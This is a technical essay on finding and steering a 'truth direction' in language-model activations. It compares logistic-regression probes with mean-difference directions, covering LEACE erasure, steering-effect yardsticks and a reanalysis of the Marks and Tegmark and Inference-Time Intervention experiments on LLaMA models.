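Logistic regression weights each example by its error, which is about e^(−m) for an example classified correctly with a large score m. As the weight vector w gets longer, every score grows in proportion. Suppose one example scores 1 and another scores 1.5 when w has length 1. At length 10 their scores are 10 and 15, and the first example has about 148 times the weight of the second. At length 20 it has about 22,000 times the weight. In the limit, the direction ŵ is a weighted sum of only the examples with the smallest scores, which are called the support vectors.

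Adding a thousand easy statements to the training set would generally change δ but leave ŵ unchanged. ŵ can depend on just a few borderline statements, so any oddities in those statements directly affect it. The number of borderline statements depends on the data, and in thousands of dimensions a large share of the training set can lie on the margin.

The maximum-margin separator also tilts to avoid interference. Suppose the noise in the worked example were zero and f ranged from −2 to 2. The true and false activations would then form two line segments parallel to θ_f, and the widest gap between them would be at right angles to θ_f. The separator would be (0.8, −0.6), 36.9° from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark explain their logistic regression results with a similar picture. They assume separable data for simplicity, but the tilt in the worked example is almost as large with overlapping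 classes.

A trained probe may be far from this limit. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost all datasets the distance to it shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing the steps from a thousand to a million roughly halves it. Because the first step from zero goes along δ when the classes are balanced, a probe that stops early may still be fairly close to the mean difference. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different limit. With an L2 penalty, the direction approaches the maximum-margin separator only as the penalty goes to zero, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and colleagues (2004). The theorem also applies to probes without a bias, like those of Marks and Tegmark. Adding a bias as an extra coordinate gives a slightly different separator, because the bias then counts towards the length that the method minimises.

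### Removing a direction

The mean difference also determines what ablation must remove from activations so that no linear classifier can recover a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier does better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any loss that is convex in the score, such as the logistic loss.

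If the class means are equal, every linear probe has the same average score in both classes. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score, so the probe can't do better than a constant with that score. To prove the converse, suppose that no linear probe beats a constant. Then w = 0, with the best constant as the bias, minimizes the loss, so the gradient with respect to w is zero there. That gradient is −π(1 − π)δ, so the mean difference δ must be zero.

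This result determines which direction to ablate. Ablating a unit vector u changes the difference between the class means from δ to δ − (u·δ)u, which is zero only if u is parallel to δ. Ablating any other single direction therefore leaves some information about truth that a linear probe can detect.

In the worked example, removing the Fisher discriminant reduces the distance between the class means from 2 to 1.13, and a new linear probe fitted to what remains would be right 61% of the time. Removing δ leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution for true and false statements, so a new probe would be right 50% of the time. Deleting δ therefore removes more information about truth than deleting the direction that classifies best. An earlier erasure method by Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removes the directions of several classifiers in turn, and the theorem explains why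 removing just one of these directions is generally not enough.

The theorem is also relevant to experiments in which ablating a probe's direction has no effect, such as the Minerva-7B study described earlier. Unless the ablated direction was close to δ, information about truth could still be read linearly from the activations afterwards.

Belrose and colleagues also derive the erasure that changes activations least on average. For true and false statements it is

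r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the mean of all the activations. It uses both directions, each for the job it suits. The Fisher discriminant measures how much to correct each activation, and the correction moves the activation along δ. In the worked example its average squared change is 1.38, about half the 2.69 that results from setting the component along δ to zero.

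As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, the guarantee does not cover AUROC, which depends on rankings, so a linear score can be informative by that measure even when the class means are equal. For example, suppose that false statements all score 0, while true statements score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a random true statement outranks a random false one 90% of the time. This can't happen if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

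Later layers are also nonlinear and can recover what a linear probe cannot. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used LEACE at layer 9 of an image model to erase linear information about whether a bird's background was land or water, and trained the model with the erasure in place. At that layer, a refitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The two classes had equal means at layer 9 but different covariances, and the next layers turned the difference in covariance back into a difference in means. Training may have strengthened this recovery, so a frozen language model might recover less.

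### Which direction the later layers use

The identities above hold for any activations with the stated means and covariances. Treating δ as the truth direction also assumes that changing a statement's truth value shifts its activation along one fixed direction, and that no other feature differs on average between the true and false statements. Fel and colleagues state much the same conditions. In their bird experiment, they meet the second condition by placing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds, so the birds' features cancel in the mean difference.

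Even if both assumptions hold, δ may not have the largest effect on the model's output, because the effect depends on how the later layers use the activation. Suppose they compute a score v·x, where v has length one, and answer "true" when the score is high. Adding a unit vector u to the activation changes the score by v·u. In the worked example, if v is the truth direction, a step of length one changes the score by 1 along δ and by 0.83 along the Fisher discriminant. If v is the Fisher discriminant, these two values are swapped, and the classifier's direction steers better.

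The second case is plausible. Cancelling interference would help a language model's later layers detect whether a statement is true, just as it helps a probe, and training could lead them to do so. The geometry therefore explains why logistic regression and the mean difference give different directions, but not why the mean difference should have the larger causal effect.

Two arguments favour δ without requiring knowledge of v. The first relies on the shift assumption. If true and false activations differ only by a shift of δ, then adding δ to the false activations gives them the same distribution as the true ones. The outputs of the later layers then also have the same distribution as for true statements, whether or not those layers are linear. This does not hold if the model also stores truth at other tokens, which adding δ here leaves unchanged. The argument also applies only to adding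 the whole of δ, and does not show that δ has the largest effect for its length.

The other argument comes from a follow-up post to LEACE by the research group EleutherAI, which describes edits along δ as optimal in the worst case. For linear scores, the reasoning can be reconstructed from the convexity argument above. Any linear score with weights v that predicts truth better than a constant is higher on average for true statements, so v·δ is positive. A push along δ therefore moves every such score towards "true", though the argument doesn't determine how far. No other direction has this property, because for any other direction u there is some v with v·δ positive and v·u negative. In the worked example, v = (0.5, 0.87) labels 60% of statements correctly, but a push along the Fisher discriminant moves its score slightly towards "false".

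A tilt of 34.3° reduces the component along δ by only 17%, so one interfering feature of this kind can't account for the almost sixfold difference between the effects that Marks and Tegmark measured. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and many overlapping features, and the tilt can be much larger. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, directions chosen to classify well had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, or angles of roughly 63° to 76°.

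Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction's component along δ alone determines how well it steers a model. For a range of directions, they predicted the steering effect from the direction's cosine with δ and how hard the model can be pushed along it for a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. They compared these predictions with the measured effects, setting the effect of δ to 1. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had a predicted effect of 0.38 and a measured effect of 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.33 and 0.25 in Qwen3.5-9B. For a direction closer to δ, the predicted and measured effects were almost identical in both models (0.74 and 0.74 in Llama, 0.79 and 0.80 in Qwen). Treating δ as the direction the later layers use is therefore a reasonable approximation for truth in these two models, although it overstates how well the probe steers.

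The predictions were less accurate in other cases. In Gemma-3-12B, the direction close to the best probe had a predicted effect of 0.33 on truthfulness and a measured effect of 0.64. For sentiment, the measured effects near the best probe were higher than predicted in all three models. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that in Llama and Qwen the part of the push perpendicular to δ also changes sentiment. They attribute the Gemma results to a large component of its mean difference that is useful neither for classifying nor for steering, and that lowers the mean difference's cosine with every other direction. If so, Gemma's mean difference is itself not closely aligned with the direction that changes the model's answers.

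## How the gap in causal effect is measured

The result of a steering experiment depends on where the researcher adds the vector, how long the vector is, and how the researcher scores the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark's choice on each of these points affects how large the gap between logistic regression and the mean difference appears.

### Where to intervene

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find where to intervene. Their prompt contained two labelled example statements and then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", whose label the model had to supply. A second version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They ran the model on the true version and saved the residual-stream activation at every token and layer. They then ran it on the false version many times,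 each time replacing one activation with its saved counterpart, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.

In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represents the city. The second already contained the answer, since decoding it directly gave words like "true" and "TRUE". The third was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that it stores whether the statement is true. They fitted their probes at the full stop in the last layer of this third group, and added their steering vectors to every activation in the group.

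The patching result does not fully establish the hypothesis. Copying a whole activation from the Toronto run also transfers anything else that differs between the runs, such as which city the statement is about. In LLaMA-2-70B, patching showed the end-of-statement pattern for `cities` but not for `sp_en_trans`, the dataset used in the steering tests. The model may therefore represent the truth of `sp_en_trans` statements partly at other tokens.

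Adding the vector at several layers can also shift the residual stream by several times the vector's length, because the copy added at one layer is still present when the next is added. This applies equally to every probe direction.

### The normalized indirect effect

In the steering test, two labelled statements about Spanish words came before an unlabelled one. Marks and Tegmark measured the probability difference PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) and averaged it over true statements (PD⁺) and false ones (PD⁻). They then added the vector θ to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the averages again. With an asterisk for the averages after the intervention, the normalized indirect effects (NIEs) are

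false to true: (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

true to false: (PD⁺\* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺).

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Statements | Intervention | P(TRUE) | P(FALSE) | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| True | θ subtracted | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| False | None | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| False | θ added | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The gap in PD between true and false statements is 1.20. Adding θ to the false statements raises their PD by 0.60, for an NIE of 0.50. Subtracting θ from the true statements lowers their PD by 0.95, for an NIE of 0.79.

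An intervention can also produce a middling NIE by damaging the model. If it disrupts the model so badly that neither label gets any probability, PD is 0 for every statement, and in this example the NIEs are 0.42 and 0.58. Whenever an intervention leaves true and false statements with the same PD, the two NIEs add up to exactly 1. Their sum exceeds 1 only if the steered false statements have a higher PD than the steered true ones. For the mean difference fitted to `cities`, the sum in LLaMA-2-13B is well above 1, so damage alone can't explain that result.

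The probability scale can also exaggerate differences between vectors. Suppose the model's log-odds of "TRUE" over "FALSE" are −4 for false statements and 4 for true ones, and no other answer gets any probability. A vector that shifts the log-odds a quarter of the way from −4 to 4 has an NIE of 0.105, while one that shifts them three quarters of the way has an NIE of 0.895. The second vector's effect is three times as large as the first's in log-odds, but more than eight times as large in NIE.

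Counting changed answers can miss a large effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an intervention that reduced a model's log-odds preference for the right name by 47% but changed only 4% of its answers.

### The scaling rule and its consequence

The length of a probe's weight vector w has no meaning for steering, so the researcher has to choose one. Marks and Tegmark scale each vector to a θ for which p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺), so that adding θ to the average false activation gives it the same probe score as the average true one. The derivation below shows how this rule affects the comparison, and is not in their paper.

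Write θ = kw. Equal probabilities require equal scores, so

w·(μ⁻ + kw) = w·μ⁺,

which gives k = w·δ/‖w‖² and

θ = (w·δ/‖w‖²) w.

A probe's steering vector is the orthogonal projection of the mean difference δ onto the probe direction w. Its length is ‖δ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and δ. The mean-difference probe has w = δ, so its steering vector is δ. The logistic regression steering vector is therefore shorter than δ whenever the two point in different directions, and it gets shorter as the angle between them grows.

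Suppose again that the later layers compute a score v·x, where v has length one. Adding δ changes the score by v·δ, and adding θ changes it by ‖δ‖ cos φ times the cosine between v and w. If v points along δ, these changes are ‖δ‖ and ‖δ‖ cos²φ, so the ratio of the effects is cos²φ. One factor of cos φ comes from the direction of θ and the other from its shorter length. If v points along w, logistic regression has found exactly the direction that the later layers use, but both changes are ‖δ‖ cos φ, so under this rule it only ties with the mean difference.

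| Angle φ | Length of θ relative to δ | Effect ratio, v along δ | Same, at equal length | Effect ratio, v along w | Same, at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1 | 3.86 |

If v lies between δ and w, the ratio is between cos²φ and 1. In this linear picture, the logistic regression vector can have the larger causal effect only if v is tilted further from δ than w is.

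Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a closely related result for interchange interventions. To first order, swapping the component along a unit vector d has an average effect of (d·v)(d·m), where m is the average change in the activation between the two inputs and v is the gradient of the output. With m = δ, this equals the effect of adding θ, because adding θ gives the average false statement the same component along w as the average true statement.

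This is a reasonable argument for the scaling rule, since the rule ties the size of the push to a change that occurs naturally. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where a feature f interferes with truth, θ is (1.37, −0.93). Adding θ moves the average false activation almost exactly to where a true statement with f = −1.1 would lie, and f has a standard deviation of 2. However, a small effect under the rule could come from a poor direction, a short vector, or both.

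In LLaMA-2-13B, the effects of the two vectors differ almost sixfold. If the later layers read along δ, this ratio would require an angle of about 66° between the vectors under the scaling rule, or about 80° at equal length. Both angles are rough estimates because the NIE isn't linear in the score. A rerun at equal length would help to show how much of the gap comes from the scaling, but nobody appears to have published one. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for experiments of this kind, repeated the mean-difference intervention in LLaMA-2-13B and matched the original effects to within 0.03, but it compared the logistic regression probes only on accuracy.

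### What other yardsticks hold fixed

| Yardstick | What it holds fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling rule | The change in the probe's own score, from average false to average true | Shortens vectors that point away from δ |
| Equal length | The distance that the activation moves | The same distance can be ordinary along one direction and extreme along another |
| Equal side effect | The change in predictions on unrelated text | Disturbance on the task itself may differ |
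| Interchange | The range of values, which come from real inputs | Gives a small push where activations vary little |
| Intervention loss | The correct output after the change | Requires a known correct output |
| Ablation | The component along the direction, set to a constant | The model may hold the information elsewhere |
| DAS reference | The effect of a direction trained on the model's output | The training can inflate that effect |
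| Completeness and selectivity | The probes that judge the edited activation | Does not measure the model's answers |

**Equal length** is the simplest alternative, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. In the birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues, the variance of the activations was 0.02 along the least-squares probe and 8.28 along the DAS direction. A step of length one is therefore about seven standard deviations along the first and about a third of one along the second. Scale also differs between models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that the same steering coefficient produced a perturbation three times as large in a Qwen model as in a Gemma model, relative to the length of the activations, so it compared directions using perturbations of matched relative size.

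That paper also checked whether the effect rises steadily with the strength of the intervention. Along a direction fitted where the true answer and the instructed answer coincide, the number of truthful answers rose from 108 to 148 out of 517 over the range of strengths tested. A direction fitted to mixed data was better at detecting truth, but the share of truthful answers varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing a range of strengths is more informative than testing only one, at which a vector may have been too weak or too strong.

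**Equal side effect** compares vectors that disturb the model equally on text unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker measured the disturbance as

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

over 200 sentences from Wikipedia. Here p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token distributions without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at the same small K.

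Matching K favors probes more than the scaling rule does. In their models, a direction close to the best probe could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean difference for the same K, whereas the scaling rule would have made it shorter. If the later layers read along δ, the effect ratio is cos φ times the ratio of the lengths. At 75° and a length ratio of 1.4, that is 0.36, compared with 0.07 under the scaling rule. The probe still does worse on truthfulness at equal K, but ratios measured at equal K can't be compared with ratios measured under the scaling rule. Directions with equal K on neutral sentences may also disturb the model unequally on the questions it has to answer.

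**Interchange** doesn't require choosing a strength, because each swapped value comes from a real input. Emneby and colleagues scored their swaps by intervention loss, the squared difference between the model's output and the correct output for the new value. They also measured "causal operativity", the average absolute change in the output. A direction can score highly on this second measure even if it moves the answer the wrong way.

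Intervention loss can be used only when the correct answer is known, as with a person's decade of birth or a small transformer trained on an artificial random process whose correct predictions can be computed. For truth, the nearest substitute is the model's output on true statements, which the NIE already uses. An NIE of 1.3 looks better than an NIE of 1, but a loss would count the extra 0.3 as an error because it overshoots the target.

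A DAS direction can serve as a reference for how much effect one direction can have. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

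In their two-dimensional example, changing the input moves the activation by (1, 0), and the output has gradient (1, 1). Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207. The effect along the halfway direction exceeds 1 because copying that component also changes the second coordinate, which the change of input did not.

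Most of the excess effect of DAS disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the network's natural effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. A probe with half the effect of a DAS direction may therefore already match the effect of the whole activation. Their recommended reference is whole-activation patching at the same site, because it involves no training.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses **ablation**. It removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its main task. Its erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel and colleagues and can remove a lot of other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares INLP with two more targeted methods, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes the directions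 that separate the class means.

In one test by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the model's word-prediction accuracy was 57.0% before any removal. INLP lowered it to 17.0%, but the corresponding removal of random directions lowered it to 9.2%, so the drop is no evidence that the model needs the property. Mean projection lowered accuracy to 44.6%, compared with 56.7% for its random control, and LEACE lowered it to 48.2%, compared with 56.5% for its control. Whether this experiment shows anything about the property therefore depends on the removal method.

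Random directions are also the usual control for steering, but a single one is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of the targeted outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The probe direction still had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 23.7 points relative to the random direction at the lower strength. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions and removed the rest of a model's representation. With as few as three directions kept, accuracy ranged from the full model's level to far below it. A conclusion based on a single random baseline could therefore depend on chance.

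Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with δ. Directions for other real features are a stronger control. Marks and Tegmark included one control of this kind, steering with directions fitted to likely and unlikely nonfactual text.

**Completeness** measures how fully an edit to an activation gives the target property its new value, and **selectivity** measures how little the edit changes other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines them into "reliability", their harmonic mean. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45. Leaving the activation unchanged has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

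*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To measure selectivity, it compares a separate probe's predicted probabilities for another property before and after the edit. It divides the total variation distance between them by the largest distance possible from the probabilities before the edit, then subtracts the result from 1. If the probabilities change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.2, the largest possible distance is 0.8, and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

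Researchers seldom check what else a truth steering vector changes, so measuring selectivity would be useful. Completeness is less suitable for comparing logistic regression with the mean difference. If the probe used to measure completeness is a logistic regression, the vector of a given length that raises its score most is the one along the probe's own weights. The comparison would therefore favour logistic regression regardless of how the model's answers changed.

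### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The input reaches the output only through the third unit, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which can affect it, is always 0.

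Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and swaps in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although the swap doesn't change the third unit, which normally transmits the signal. The difference between the inputs in the first unit changes the second unit from 0 to 2, a value that no input produces.

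Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP, a component that processes each token separately. Copying the entire MLP activation from a sentence with the names in the opposite order strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Copying only the component along the DAS direction weakened it by 47%. Part of this direction cannot affect the MLP's output, so removing that part should not matter if the direction is genuine. Removing it reduced the effect from 47% to 13.5%.

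Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues (2024) reject the dormant-pathway interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, because describing its hidden units in rotated coordinates would make the illusory direction the one that transmits the signal. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a real network, where such a rotation would have to mix different components. They also consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. A DAS direction there had an effect of 141%, and a comparable removal reduced it only to 128%.

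Truth probes use residual stream activations, but steering with their vectors can still push those activations outside their normal range. If φ is the angle between the scaled logistic regression vector θ and the mean difference δ, then θ is the sum of cos²φ × δ and a part perpendicular to δ, of length ‖δ‖ sin φ cos φ. At 75°, the perpendicular part is almost four times as long as the part along δ. Changing a statement's truth value doesn't move activations along the perpendicular part on average, so if adding this part changes the model's answer, it may do so through a pathway that the model doesn't use for truth.

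This kind of illusion would inflate the effect of the logistic regression vector, so it probably doesn't explain why the mean difference has a larger effect. The vector's perpendicular part could instead disrupt the model and reduce its effect. Steering with the two parts separately would distinguish these cases. Large multiples of the mean difference, or copies of it added at many layers, can also push activations beyond where true statements lie.

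### A protocol for reporting the gap

A study that compares the causal effects of two probe directions should report the following:

1. **The probes.** Give the penalty, any rescaling of the activations, the number of training statements and the cosine between w and δ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) left logistic regression out of its main analysis because the probe's direction depends on the penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every penalty it tried, so accuracy gives little guidance on which direction to use.
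2. **The site.** List the tokens and layers that receive the vector, and give the effect of copying the whole activation there. Run the patching on the same kind of statement as the steering test.
3. **The dose.** Plot the effect of each vector over a range of lengths in both directions, and mark the lengths given by the scaling rule, by equal length and by equal KL divergence on neutral text. If one vector leads at all three, the ranking doesn't depend on the yardstick.
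4. **The answers.** Report log-odds alongside the NIE for both directions of change, and the total probability on the two labels. A falling total suggests damage.
5. **The controls.** Steer with many random directions and with directions for unrelated features, at the same doses. Split each probe's vector into its parts along and perpendicular to δ, and test each part alone.
6. **The uncertainty.** Test on a topic outside the training data and resample whole statements to obtain intervals. Refit the probes on different training samples as well, because a direction that changes between fits can also change its causal effect.

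## The LLaMA-2 experiments that found the gap

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered a model with both a probe's weights and a mean difference a few months before Marks and Tegmark did. They used a smaller model and a looser notion of truth, and also found that the mean difference worked better.

### Probe weights and mean shift on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues wanted LLaMA-7B to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They turned its reference answers into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs with true or false labels. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of each pair and fitted a separate linear probe to each head. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, labelled 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. It was far more accurate than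 the model's own answers, which suggested that the model's activations contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

Their method, inference-time intervention, steers only the heads with the most accurate probes (48 heads in their preferred setting). They add ασu to the output of each chosen head at every token the model generates, where u is a unit vector, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along u, and α sets the strength. For u, they tried both the probe's weights and the direction from the mean of the false pairs to the mean of the true ones. They called the second option "mass mean shift", and Marks and Tegmark took the name "mass-mean probe" from it.

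The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Li and colleagues searched for the best α separately for each direction.

| Direction | Best α | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple-choice accuracy | KL from unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
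| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean shift | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The mean shift raised the main score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the written answers, which could be a weakness, but the directions rank in the same order on the multiple-choice scores, which don't require a grader. Evasive answers don't explain the mean shift's larger gain, since its informative share was about 94%, close to the 96% or so for the probe weights. The informative share is calculated by dividing the main score by the truthful share.

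The mean shift also disturbed the model more, with a KL divergence on ordinary web text 4.5 times that of the probe weights. This may be partly because α is measured in standard deviations. Activations tend to vary more along the mean difference, which isn't adjusted to avoid interfering features, so one standard deviation is a longer step. In the earlier two-coordinate example, that step is 1.7 times as long along the mean difference as along the Fisher discriminant. The separate searches for α partly reduce this concern, because they allowed larger values for the probe weights, which still did best at 15. A comparison at equal KL would be fairer, and the mean shift's lead might well be smaller.

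Convergence to the maximum-margin separator probably doesn't explain the gap here, because it requires perfectly separable data. A head in LLaMA-7B outputs only 128 numbers, Li and colleagues had thousands of labelled pairs, and even the best head's probe made many mistakes. The tilt away from interfering features can still explain the gap, because it also occurs when the classes overlap.

Li and colleagues used the mean shift for their other experiments. It raised the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. They simply chose the direction that worked best, while Marks and Tegmark made the choice part of an argument about how models represent truth.

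### The design of Marks and Tegmark's test

TruthfulQA makes it hard to isolate a truth direction. Its questions are intentionally misleading, and Li and colleagues fitted and tested their directions on questions from the same benchmark. A direction could therefore improve the model's answers by moving it away from popular misconceptions, without representing truth in general. Marks and Tegmark instead used simple statements and tested each direction on a topic absent from its training data.

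The LLaMA-2 experiments used directions fitted to four sets of statements: `cities` alone, `cities` with its negations, `larger_than` alone, and `larger_than` with `smaller_than`. Each direction was tested on `sp_en_trans`, which has 354 statements about Spanish words. A direction that represents only the association between cities and countries, or the sizes of numbers, shouldn't have much effect there.

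The prompt for the 13-billion-parameter models begins with labelled examples. In the first, the statement that "jirafa" means "giraffe" is labelled TRUE, and in the last, the statement that "aire" means "silver" is labelled FALSE. An unlabelled statement follows, ending with "This statement is:", and the model has to supply the label. Marks and Tegmark put the Spanish statements in this last position one at a time. The answer is easy to score because only the probabilities of two labels matter, but the test measures how the model labels a statement, not whether it would write something true on its own.

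In LLaMA-2-13B, they fitted the directions at layer 14 and added the steering vector at two tokens in each of layers 8 to 14, changing fourteen activations in all. They scaled each vector by the rule described earlier, which makes the logistic regression vector shorter than the mean-difference vector whenever the two point in different directions.

### Results by method and scale

The final version of the paper gives results for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Each average below is the mean of eight NIEs, one for each combination of the four training sets and two kinds of change.

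| Model | Training data | Change | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | `cities` | False to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | `cities` | True to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | All four sets | Average of both | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | All four sets | Average of both | 0.79 | 0.83 |

On LLaMA-2-13B, the smaller model, the mean difference has on average three times the effect of logistic regression. Averaged over both kinds of change, the ratio is about five for `cities` and two and a half for the other three training sets, where the average effects are about 0.27 for logistic regression and 0.68 for the mean difference. The gap therefore isn't limited to `cities`, but quoting only the familiar `cities` comparison of 13% against 77% overstates its usual size.

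The gap almost disappears on the larger model because logistic regression improves much more than the mean difference does. From the smaller model to the larger one, the average effect rises by 0.55 for logistic regression and by 0.11 for the mean difference.

Across the two models, the mean difference has the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Averaging the two kinds of change for each model and training set gives seven of eight, the count Marks and Tegmark report. Both counts make the mean difference look like the safer choice, but in each a lead of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.64.

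Marks and Tegmark point out that the probes had very similar accuracies on the Spanish statements despite these differences in effect. Transfer accuracy to that dataset could exceed 95%. Accuracies this high are a poor way to distinguish two directions, because each misclassifies only a few statements.

There are at least three possible reasons why logistic regression steers so much better in the 70B model:

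- **The two directions may lie closer together.** The 70B model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, compared with 5,120 in the 13B model, so there is more room for features to be nearly at right angles. With less interference, a classifier has less reason to tilt. If the later layers read truth along the mean difference, the ratio of 0.79 to 0.83 would imply an angle of only about 13° under the scaling rule.
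- **The later layers may read along the classifier's direction.** In that case, the two vectors tie under the scaling rule, although logistic regression would win at equal length.
- **The measure may be close to its limit.** The probability difference can't go below −1 or above 1. If a model is already confident about its labels, two vectors of quite different strengths can both push it to nearly the same probabilities.

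Measuring the cosine between the two directions in each model would help separate the first two explanations, and rerunning the experiment with vectors of equal length would help further. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities would test the third. The intervention site is another complication. Patching in the 70B model did not show the end-of-statement pattern for Spanish statements, so the vectors may have been added where the model represents only part of the information it uses.

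Two models are also too few to establish a trend with scale. In a comment on *how well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors says that a revision added experiments on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, and that truth probes seemed to generalise better in the larger models. This fits the idea that larger models have a cleaner truth direction that any method can find more easily. But the comment is about classification, and good classification didn't guarantee a large causal effect in the 13B model.

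### The December 2023 version

An earlier version of the paper, from December 2023, has no 70B results. It compares LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-13B, the model of the same size from Meta's previous generation. These are its NIEs for probes trained on cities:

| Training data | Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
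| `cities` | Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| `cities` | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| `cities` + `neg_cities` | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| `cities` + `neg_cities` | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| `cities` + `neg_cities` | CCS | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The mean difference has a larger effect than logistic regression in all eight comparisons, and on average its effect is a little over twice as large in both models. So the gap also occurs in a second model, though a closely related one, and it is much smaller than sixfold there.

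Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has a larger effect than logistic regression in every comparison, even though it uses no truth labels to fit its direction. Marks and Tegmark do still have to pair each statement with its negation. Logistic regression's smaller effect therefore isn't due to a lack of information, since it was fitted to the same statements with their labels. In Li and colleagues' experiment, CCS did slightly worse than the probe weights, so it is not reliably the better of the two for steering.

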